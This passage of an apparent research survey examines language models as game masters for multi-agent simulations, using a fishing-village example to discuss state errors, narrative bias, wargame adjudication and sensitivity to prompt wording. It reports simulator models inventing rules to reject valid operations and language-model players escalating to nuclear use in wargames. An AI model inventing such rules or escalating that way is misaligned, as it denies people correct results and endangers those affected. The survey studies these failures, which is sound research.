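The rise in the last row comes mainly from repetitive operations, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. In the coded fishery, landing fish changes three values (the stock, the player's landings and the ledger), so even this simple world requires updates as large as those the models often got wrong.

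The scoring is strict, because one wrong value makes the whole state wrong. Some values were also impossible to predict, such as the exact time the code ran. But such values appeared in only 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of the errors. Letting the models reason before answering helped little, and the best score on changed states was still only 24.7%.

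Some models invented rules that the code did not contain. One operation added three wildlife observations to a database. Three models wrongly rejected them for having invalid latitudes. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart.

Many failures would be hard to notice in a trace. When an operation changed three or more values and the predicted state was wrong, four of the seven models still produced exactly the right message in 50 to 64% of cases. In the fishery, this would be like Ana receiving the correct message, "10 tonnes landed", from a game master that did not reduce the stock. She would have no reason to suspect an error until a later result depended on the stock.

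### Errors about hidden state

*EnvSimBench* gives the model the current state, but a game master that works in free text has to reconstruct it from the story so far. Some consequences don't appear in the text. In an example from Long and colleagues, an agent deletes a file and the computer prints nothing, yet a later attempt to open the file must fail.

Long and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with their full system, which stores state and checks updates, using GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as simulators. In seven environments, another language model scored each predicted response against the real one from 0 to 100. The full system raised the average score from 69.5 to 75.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 68.7 to 75.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

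The difference was much larger over whole runs. Like Li and colleagues, they replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The results below include WebShop, an online shop, and two text games that both studies used, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (simple science experiments). Li and colleagues averaged their figures over seven agents, so only the ratios are comparable between the studies.

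| Study and simulator | Environment | Success in real environment | Success in simulation | Success on replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trained Qwen 2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues, trained Qwen 2.5 7B | SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| Li and colleagues, trained Qwen 2.5 7B | WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
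| Long and colleagues, prompting only | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Long and colleagues, full system | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Long and colleagues, prompting only | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Long and colleagues, full system | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

When the simulator relied on prompting alone, agents in ALFWorld succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks, but only 3% of their action sequences worked in the real game. Long and colleagues describe a typical case in which the agent tried to place an object with "put", a command the real game does not accept. The prompted simulator described a successful placement, and its later output was consistent with that false state. The full system reported that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the correct command, "move".

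The first mistake in this case is about a rule, but the harm comes from the false state that follows. A simulator that misjudges a common command will probably repeat the mistake in every run that needs that command, so its errors are far from independent. The case also shows why a trace's coherence is weak evidence that it is accurate.

Li and colleagues' simulators did much better in ALFWorld, but they had trained on 40,000 recorded runs and started with a full description of the scene. Online shopping, where a search can return almost anything, remained difficult even after training on 70,000 runs. A researcher studying a new situation among AI agents has no such recordings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way, and safety studies often examine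 such interventions.

### Facts from many turns ago

Ma and colleagues use film-based stories to test whether a narrator keeps to facts it has established. The test compares the narration with what the auditing language models have recorded so far, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. For example, the narrator may invent a bridge, but it may not put a character on the bridge and then describe that character in a doorway without explanation.

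Across six narrators, the share of runs containing a conflict with an established fact ranged from 40% (GPT-5.2) to 68% (Qwen3-235B). The adversarial player was only part of the cause. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a cooperative player instead, the share fell only from 60% to 56%, though the average run lengthened from 22 turns to 46. Three different language models used as auditors gave similar results, finding fact conflicts in 60, 64 and 67% of GPT-4o mini's runs.

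These results also allow a rough check on whether failures are independent across turns. If GPT-5.2 failed at a constant rate that left 42% of runs free of contradictions after 20 turns, the average run would last about 23 turns. The actual average was 33, so some runs must have stayed free of contradictions much longer than a constant rate implies. One reason may be that little happened in them. GPT-5.2 covered only 9.9% of the intended plot on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 covered 15.4% in about half as many turns. A narrator that avoids contradictions by letting little happen would be a poor game master for a crisis.

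### Simulated tools in safety tests

Safety researchers have used language models as stand-ins for real systems since at least 2023. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, introduced ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 imitates tools such as email or banking software so that researchers can look for dangerous behaviour without risking real accounts. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world. This check does not estimate how many dangerous actions the emulation missed, for example because it returned an error where a real bank would have transferred the money.

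*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of the same approach, compares simulators with one another. It had a language model simulate 100 workplace scenarios, from emergency triage to customs processing, and scored agents on 382 tasks against written criteria. The same eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best agent under all three simulators, so a model can be good at acting in a simulated world without being good at simulating one.

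In one triage task, GPT-5.2, acting as the simulator, invented two empty rooms. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed, because the task required a room that another patient had just left. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist out of a staff list. The agent's score therefore partly reflected the simulator's mistakes.

In a third, less clear example, GPT-5.2 refused a product return because the 30-day limit had passed. Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule, but the refusal seems defensible, since the order record mentioned a 30-day limit and the delivery was more than two years old by the simulated date. There is no real shop to check the decision against. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to create the tasks and check that agents could solve them, which gives that simulator an advantage. Some of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement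 with Gemini rather than error.

Comparisons between agents were more robust than absolute scores. The Gemini and Qwen simulators agreed on which agent was better in 24 of 28 pairs, although they might also share some errors. This agreement does not show how many of the failures would occur in a real workplace, which ToolEmu's evaluators tried to determine. Replaying actions in a real environment, as Long and colleagues did, gives firmer evidence than human judgement about whether a failure is real, but dangerous actions must do no harm there. Researchers often use a simulation because they have no such environment.

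### Outcomes with no reference answer

All these tests compare the simulation with executed code, a real environment, a ledger of facts or written criteria, and they typically have one acting agent. The game master of the fishery also has to decide how the inspector reacts to Ben, whether a rumour spreads and who believes it, and no program can supply the correct answers to those questions. Good scores on text games would make the fishery's arithmetic more credible, but they would not show that its inspector behaves like a real one. Predicting how people react may depend on different knowledge, so poor scores on database updates would not show that the inspector is unrealistic either.

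Several players also create errors that a single-agent test cannot contain. The game master might record the right stock but tell Ana about Ben's secret landing, which she had no way of seeing. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes to judge a simulator by whether an agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. For several players, one could measure this separately for each player $i$ as

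$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \left| \pi_i(a \mid o_i) - \pi_i(a \mid \hat{o}_i) \right|,$$

where $\pi_i$ gives the probabilities of the player's actions $a$ after the correct observation $o_i$ or the game master's version $\hat{o}_i$. If the leak lowers the probability that Ana keeps to her quota from 0.9 to 0.4, and she otherwise lands 25 tonnes, $D$ is 0.5 for her and could be zero for Ben. An average over the players would hide half of the effect.

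An experiment with a coded version of the fishery could fill part of the gap. The same language-model players would act in two worlds, one run by code and the other by a game master with the same rules in its prompt. At each step, researchers would compare the stock, the ledger and what each player learns, and sample the players' next actions under both sets of observations. They would then let both worlds run freely for ten seasons rather than only replay a fixed list of actions, because Ben might have acted differently if he had received the correct information. Repeating the experiment with two, four and eight players under the same rules could show whether accuracy falls as more players act.

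Predictions of social reactions have to be checked against how people react. Researchers could give 200 participants the inspector's role, pay them according to how the season ends, and present Ben's offer exactly as the game master receives it. They could then compare the share of participants who accept, which would have a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points, with how often the game master's inspector accepts. If 20% of participants accepted but the game master's inspector accepted in 60% of runs, the expected stock next season would be 88.75 tonnes in the simulation, compared with 96.25 tonnes at the participants' rate. Participants risk much less than an inspector who could lose a job, so records of real inspections would be a better reference wherever they exist.

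## Whether the game master favours good stories over likely outcomes

If real inspectors accept 20% of bribes and the game master's inspector accepts 60%, running the simulation more often won't bring the two figures together. Let $p$ be the probability of an outcome in the world that a researcher wants to model, and $q$ the probability with which the game master produces it. If the outcome occurs in a share $\hat q$ of $N$ independent runs, the expected squared error of that share is

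$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q - p)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

The last term is random error. For the bribes, its square root is about 5 percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000. The difference $q-p$ is a bias, here 40 points, that does not change with the number of runs. Tests of transition accuracy measure how often a simulator is wrong, but they seldom show whether its errors tend to be in the same direction.

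### Three sources of tilt

People mostly write about things worth telling. A season in which Ana and Ben keep to their quota makes a poor story, and when a story mentions a secret catch, someone usually discovers it. A language model trained on such text will probably make too much happen in a simulated fishing village and expose secrets too soon.

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) measured a similar imbalance for occupations in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*. Professionals such as engineers and teachers make up 10.4% of the world's workers but 52.2% of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books. Unskilled work, farming, forestry and fishing account for 40.2% of workers but 1.7% of mentions. When eight language models invented characters, only 0.7 to 6.4% of the characters worked in this second group, which includes Ana and Ben. Events may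 well show the same pattern, but this count doesn't cover them.

A different tilt comes from the way language models produce text. They give most of the probability to typical continuations, and the sampling settings can strengthen this preference. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a single token decides whether the inspector notices Ben's catch, with a probability of 10% for "yes" and 90% for "no". At $T=0.5$, the probability of "yes" falls to 1.2%. If it had started at 1%, it would fall to about 1 in 9,800. In both cases the probability approaches zero as $T$ does. Training that rewards a single best answer can have a similar effect even at $T=1$.

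Training may also make a game master too agreeable. Developers train language models towards answers that people prefer, and Bian and colleagues found that the preferred answers in two preference datasets had a more positive tone. An agreeable game master might let Ben off with a warning, or have Ana forgive him by the next morning. The evidence that training causes this is only correlational. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model family, and found no general trend towards better or worse simulation of people.

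These biases can oppose each other. Storytelling habits make it more likely that someone catches Ben, while agreeableness and the preference for typical outcomes make it less likely. A game master could happen to get the detection rate right because its biases cancel out, and still be far off on the probability of storms or strikes. Multiplying every probability by the same factor would not fix this.

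For rare catastrophes, the preference for typical outcomes is the most dangerous of these biases because it leaves no sign in the traces. If a disaster has a true probability of 1% per run, 100 runs have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the game master produces it once in 9,800 runs, that chance is only 1%, and the researcher will almost certainly see 100 runs without the disaster. A disaster that occurs too often at least appears in the traces, where someone can question it. The frequency of disasters in fiction may offset some of this bias, but probably only for disasters that make good stories, and not for a slow collapse caused by a spreadsheet error.

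### Polite players and players who escalate

Most of the evidence on tilt concerns players, and it points in both directions. Bian and colleagues had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models chat in simulated chatrooms, each agent with its own social role, and compared about 179,000 of their messages with 320,000 from human conversations. The models' messages were more positive, contained fewer words of disagreement and were more similar from one to the next. Opening topics also dominated for longer. Two reasoning models, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, showed most of these tendencies less strongly.

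Bian and colleagues also varied the size of the group from 2 to 32 agents, using one small Llama model. The tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five agents. But all the human conversations were between two people, so the study cannot show how a human group of 32 would have sounded. The agents also had no goals and nothing to compete for, unlike Ana and Ben, who have a limited stock of fish.

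Pohl and colleagues compared language models with individual people. They asked 391 participants in the UK for their views on a basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated every participant from a description that included the person's real initial view. Five of the six showed no significant bias on average, but their typical error was 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

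The average hid other differences. Most models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Their answers also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to guess the initial views, all six failed to reproduce the participants' final views. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where every round starts from views that the previous round generated. The study shows that a model can get an average right and the extremes wrong, but the extreme answers in it are ordinary strong opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about rare catastrophes.

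In wargames, language-model players often look aggressive rather than agreeable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions for nations while a "world model" generated the consequences. The paper reports that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), cites another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

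More recent models escalate too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one.

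Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates when they asked models for advice in single questions. Across 76 crisis scenarios, eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers, but no model recommended use in more than 1.9%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time on each turn, independently of earlier turns, about 26% of games that long would include it, which is still well below Payne's figures. Differences in the models, scenarios and options could explain some of the gap. Models may also escalate more when a crisis is told over many turns, because such a story seems to need a climax.

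Escalation also depends on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple interventions to reduce escalation in a 14-day wargame, using a smaller model with no safety training. It reports promising first results, but these need replication with other models.

High rates of escalation do not necessarily show bias. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players make the same decisions, so only the comparison with experts shows a difference from people. When the players are the AI systems under study, their politeness or aggression is a finding, but bias in the game master is always an error because it changes the world in which the players act.

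Direct evidence about game masters is scarcer. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, the players chose the actions but reacted to consequences written by a language model, so the world model may have contributed to the escalation. Some prompts also instruct the game master to tell a story. In Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen ask theirs to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative", which favours outcomes that tie the plans together over outcomes in which plans come to nothing.

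### What wargamers know about adjudication

Human game masters faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a military game that in the 1820s settled each move with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires found the rules too slow and relied on their own judgement instead, which introduced their biases. Epstein also cites the wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards the adjudicator as the dominant player in the game, not a neutral referee.

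Wargamers distinguish several methods of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, experts decide by judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the outcome. In another method, several people estimate the odds independently and reveal their figures at the same time. The group takes the median, so that one extreme estimate has little effect, and records how far apart the estimates were.

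Epstein applied versions of these methods to 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, the player states the chance of success and lists reasons for and against. The rulebook converts the stated chance into a number that a 20-sided die has to reach, and adds a bonus or penalty based on the reasons. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance, which set the target at 9. The die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

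Epstein kept every die roll fixed and could therefore count how many outcomes changed when the adjudicator changed. The semi-rigid judges adjusted the rulebook's numbers, while the free judges set their own. The panel took the median of free judgements from four different language models.

| Adjudicator | Average chance of success | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
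|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 74.3% | – | 0% |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 69.1% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 75.3% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Opus 5, free | 74.5% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 67.2% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 75.4% | 10.6% | not measured |

The last column measures random error, and anchoring the judges to rules reduced it considerably. The averages are little evidence of systematic bias. Every adjudicator gave a higher average chance than the 58.5% the players claimed, but so did the rulebook, and Epstein had no correct rulings to compare them with.

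An average can also hide large changes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 the other way, so the number of successes rose by only 8. A game master could be too harsh on bribery and too lenient on storms while its overall success rate looked normal. Some of the exercise's conclusions also depended on very few rulings. One depended on 15, and how often it held changed each time a judge ruled again. A conclusion that depended on 190 rulings held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first set of rulings, though in one repeat it held in only eight.

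The panel's warning signs did not work. Wide disagreement among its members did not predict which rulings differed from the rulebook's (the correlation was 0.02). The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Taking the median protects against one eccentric judge but not against a bias that all the judges share, and language models trained on similar text may well share one.

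The study is a preprint from the project that built the single exercise it covers. The judge set the odds and a die roll then decided each outcome, so the study provides no evidence on how much a language model favours good stories when it writes the outcome directly, as Concordia's game master usually does.

### A calibration test for the fishery

Researchers can measure this tilt directly if they know what the probability should be. Suppose the fishery's designer tells the game master that any unrecorded landing has a 10% chance of detection. Ben lands 15 tonnes at night in each of 100 independent runs, and the inspector catches him in 60 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

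At 10%, the expected number of detections is 10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. The 60 detections are more than 16 standard deviations above this, so chance cannot explain them. The 95% confidence interval for the game master's own detection rate is about 50 to 70%. The odds of detection are 3 to 2 instead of 1 to 9, which is 13.5 times as high.

Repeating the test with a stated chance of 90% helps to identify the cause, because each source of tilt produces a different pattern.

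| Main source of tilt | Detections when the designer sets 10% | Detections when the designer sets 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stories usually expose secrets | above 10% | above 90% |
| Typical outcomes crowd out rare ones | below 10% | above 90% |
| An agreeable inspector overlooks offences | below 10% | below 90% |

The designer can also add a dull event as a control, such as a 10% chance that rain delays the unloading. If rain delays it in 11 runs out of 100 while the inspector catches Ben in 60, the game master can follow a stated probability, and its bias toward catching Ben probably comes from the role that detection plays in the story.

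The test needs many runs when the event is rare. If the designer sets a probability of 1%, 100 runs without the event are unremarkable, because a perfectly calibrated game master would produce that result 37% of the time. Concluding with 95% confidence that the game master produces the event too seldom takes 299 runs without the event. For a probability of 0.1%, it takes 2,995.

The remedy for detection is to take the draw away from the language model. A random-number generator decides whether the inspector notices, code updates the state, and the model narrates the result. With $D_t = 1$ for detection and $u_t$ for the secret landing, the hybrid design becomes

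$$D_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.1), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, u_t, D_t), \qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The language model $p$ now appears only after the outcome is final. About 95% of batches of 100 runs will contain between 5 and 16 detections, whichever model narrates them. The draw must be done in code, because a language model that "rolls a die" in its text is only writing another likely continuation.

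Payne's simulation already draws some events at random. With a small probability, the program replaces a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2's games twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times after an accident replaced a less extreme choice. The log has to record these draws, or a reader could think the language model chose the war.

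### What the random draw leaves in place

The draw fixes how often the inspector notices the landing, but a narrator can still expose Ben in other ways. After a draw of "not detected", it might mention fish scales on the quay, which Ana finds the next day. If the narration in each of the next five turns has a 15% chance of giving Ben away, the total probability of exposure is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.85^5 \approx 0.60.$$

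That is the same 60% as before, even though the official draw works correctly. Researchers therefore need to count every way Ben's secret comes out. They can also make exposure a grounded variable that only the draw can change, and reject any event statement that contradicts it. But then Ana can't uncover the fraud by asking clever questions unless the designer codes that possibility too.

The consequences of detection can be biased too. An agreeable inspector might catch Ben in exactly 10% of runs but let him off every time, so the penalty needs its own rule or random draw. The players can also have biases. If Ben's player is too polite to offer a bribe, the detection rate hardly matters. If detection is far too common, Ben may learn that bribery isn't worthwhile, which would distort any analysis of his strategy.

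Treating the draws as independent is also an assumption. A real inspector who has caught Ben once will probably watch him more closely, so detections should come in clusters. Ten independent draws at a constant 10% would produce a realistic number of detections but would not reproduce this clustering. The designer can raise the probability after each detection, but has to choose by how much.

The 10% figure may also be wrong. If the designer has no inspection records and asks a language model for the figure, the same bias toward good stories can affect the estimate. Several independent estimates would reduce random error, but not an error they all share. Trying a range of values is safer, as with the inspector's willingness to take a bribe.

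The draw also lets researchers study rare events that the designer has thought of, because they can force an event to occur and then weight the results by its probability. Suppose a severe storm has a 1% chance per season. In 50 runs with a forced storm, the stock falls below 40 tonnes 30 times, and in 50 runs without one it does so once. The estimated probability of a collapse is then $0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 2.6\%$. Without forcing, 100 runs would contain only one storm on average, too few to show what storms do. A hazard that nobody has listed gets no draw, so how often it occurs still depends on what the language model tends to write.

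## Whether results survive changes of wording, model and random seed

A random draw in code can fix how often the inspector notices Ben's catch, but the text around that draw still depends on the prompts, the language model and chance. Suppose a researcher reports that Ana and Ben's quota collapsed in 12 of 30 runs. Someone checking this result could make three different demands:

- Repeating the run: the same prompts and settings produce the same trace, word for word.
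- Repeating the distribution: another 30 runs collapse about as often, allowing for sampling error.
- Reaching the same conclusion: the quota still tends to collapse when somebody words the scenario differently, uses another language model or changes a detail that should not matter.

A simulation can be repeatable without being robust to changes in wording. Perfectly repeatable software could produce the same trace on every run, yet rewording Ben's persona might lead to a different ending.

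### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when it always takes the most probable next token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

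The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Thinking Machines found that a server can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the number of other people using it changes. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how it splits up the sums, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one the model writes. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers, so the main cause isn't the common explanation that graphics chips do many additions at once, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

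Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the faster of two such versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same batching problem in SGLang, another program for running language models. It reports that two training runs in SGLang's deterministic mode produced identical curves. A different chip or software version may still change the results.

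Small differences matter more in a simulation than in a single answer, because an event statement counts as fact for the rest of the run. Suppose simulating ten seasons of the fishery takes 200 calls to the language model, and each call has an independent 1% chance of returning different text when the run is repeated. Only about 13% of repeat runs would then match the original exactly.

Researchers who use a model through an online provider can't control how their requests are batched, and the provider can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, requested one dated version of GPT-4o mini so that the same model would answer throughout an experiment. This works until the provider retires that version, whereas researchers who store a copy of an open model can keep using it.

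United Nations University sets a good example for simulation code by publishing the exact copy of Concordia that produced the results in its paper on the simulation builder. The builder installs that copy automatically, and the university also provides nine completed sample runs with their logs. But the language model can still vary, because the builder connects to hosted models from several companies as well as to models on the user's own computer.

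A researcher can also save every prompt and response in a log. A program can then replay a finished run without calling the language model, which is enough to check how the researcher counted collapses. But if somebody changes a prompt, the log contains no response to it, and the program has to call the model to continue the run.

### From one run to many

Repeating a run exactly helps with finding bugs, but a claim about how often the quota collapses depends on the distribution of outcomes across runs. To estimate that distribution, the researcher has to repeat the simulation with different random seeds, the starting values from which a program generates its random numbers. The game master's event statements are usually random draws already, and batching adds only a little more randomness.

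Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent people. Most relied on a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing conclusions from a single case. They also judged that none of the studies had done the necessary sensitivity analysis, which measures how results respond to changes in a model's assumptions and settings. One reason they give is that language-model simulations need far more computing power than conventional ones.

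Repeating one set-up many times shows how much results vary by chance, but not whether an equally sensible set-up would have given a different distribution of results.

### One persona in three layouts

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

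Both players had the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. In separate tests, they described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history of play in four formats. They used models from four families and ran each condition 30 times.

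When GPT-5.2 played against itself, changing the persona from a paragraph to a bulleted list reduced cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). Each player's average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. The other models and changes gave very different results.

| Largest difference in cooperation between versions (percentage points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
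|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

A researcher using GPT-5.2 could have concluded that strategic agents nearly always cooperate or that they rarely do, depending on whether the researcher had tried only the paragraph or only the bulleted list.

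The two versions differ in more than layout. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list makes it a separate instruction, so some of the shift may come from emphasis rather than layout. Even so, the shift matters, because someone turning a persona into a list could easily make the same change without noticing. The program also counted any reply it could not read after one retry as a defection, which would distort the comparison if one layout led to more unreadable replies.

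### When interaction amplifies the difference

To measure the effect of interaction, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One of them, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The others cooperate every time, defect every time or choose at random. Let $\Delta_o$ be the change in a model's cooperation rate against program $o$ when its persona changes from a paragraph to a list, and $\Delta_{\text{LLM}}$ the change when two copies of the model play each other. Then

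$$S^{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o} |\Delta_o|, \qquad S^{\text{LLM}} = |\Delta_{\text{LLM}}|, \qquad A = S^{\text{LLM}} - S^{\text{fixed}}.$$

Interaction amplifies the effect of the new layout when $A$ is positive and weakens it when $A$ is negative. For GPT-5.2, the effect was 0.271 against the programs and 0.752 between two copies of the model, so $A$ was 0.481, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.327 to 0.622. The value of $A$ was also positive for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.462) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.287), but it was negative for DeepSeek V3.2 (−0.088).

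Retaliation could explain the amplification. A slightly more aggressive player defects, the other defects in return, and cooperation breaks down. But both personas also change when two copies play each other, whereas only one changes when a model plays a program. $A$ therefore combines the effect of interaction with the effect of a second edit. Matches between a player with the paragraph and a player with the list could help separate these effects.

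The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on stricter regulation of advanced AI and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. With GPT-5.2, changing the personas from bullet points to prose hardly affected the type of action agents took, which matched in 99.7% of comparisons between paired runs, but the agent they reposted or replied to matched in only 55.1%.

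In the prose version, GPT-5.2's agents contacted the other side 5.15 percentage points more often. By the last round, stance assortativity, a measure of how strongly agents interact with others who share their views, was 0.194 lower. Gemini's results changed in the same direction, with contact with the other side 2.31 points higher and assortativity 0.035 lower. The final differences in assortativity for Claude and DeepSeek were not significant. Ye and colleagues caution that this experiment does not prove that the change in targets caused the change in the network.

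Some changes to the design had more consistent effects. Changing how likely agents were to become active in a round altered assortativity significantly for all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. The length of the agents' memory mattered for three models, but the number of posts each agent saw made little difference.

### What carries over to a game master

Neither experiment had a game master. Code applied the payoffs and managed the network, so the differences arose even though the rules were applied exactly. A hybrid design therefore does not protect a study from this problem. In a coded fishery, the code could track the fish stock exactly while Ana and Ben's willingness to keep to the quota still depended on how their persona descriptions were laid out.

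A language-model game master adds another prompt whose wording can vary. Its event statements can reach every player, so a change in its instructions might affect them all at once. The game master might also dampen differences, for example by always having the inspector step in before a dispute gets out of hand. The experiments cannot show which is more likely. Epstein's repeated rulings by language-model judges come closer, but they measured variation due to chance, not sensitivity to wording.

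Researchers could measure the game master's contribution by making the same change to Ben's persona in two versions of the fishery, one with coded rules and one with a language-model game master. If the change made keeping the quota 20 percentage points less common with coded rules and 50 points less common with the game master, the game master would have added 30 points to the effect.

When the players are the AI systems under study, their sensitivity to layout is itself a finding. A company would want to know if its purchasing agents became more aggressive when someone reformatted their instructions. The researcher should report the behaviour under both layouts, because neither layout shows the agents' true behaviour.

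### What else changes when the fine goes up

Researchers also change prompts deliberately to test cause and effect. Suppose they want to know whether a higher fine would make Ben cheat less. They raise the amount in "The fine for an unrecorded landing is \$1,000" to \$10,000 and leave the rest of the prompt alone. But the language model may then simulate a village that also differs in other ways, with a stricter inspector or a history of overfishing.

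Gui and Toubia demonstrated this problem with groceries. They asked GPT-4o mini about 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. When the price went up, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more and that the product would keep longer. These assumptions make sense for real shops, where prices tend to move together, but they spoil an experiment meant to change only one price. As prices rose, the model's demand first rose and then fell, whereas demand among about 1,000 people in a similar survey fell.

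They describe the prompt as ambiguous between two questions. One asks what customers do when the price happens to be \$5, and the other what they do when someone sets it to \$5. For the fishery, let $f$ be the fine, $u$ everything the prompt leaves open and $Y$ the event that Ben cheats. The two questions have different answers:

$$P(Y \mid f) = \sum_u P(u \mid f)\,P(Y \mid f, u), \qquad P(Y \mid do(f)) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(Y \mid f, u).$$

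$do(f)$ means that someone sets the fine without changing the background. On the left-hand side, the background $u$ varies with the fine, as happens when the model fills in the rest of the village from the prompt.

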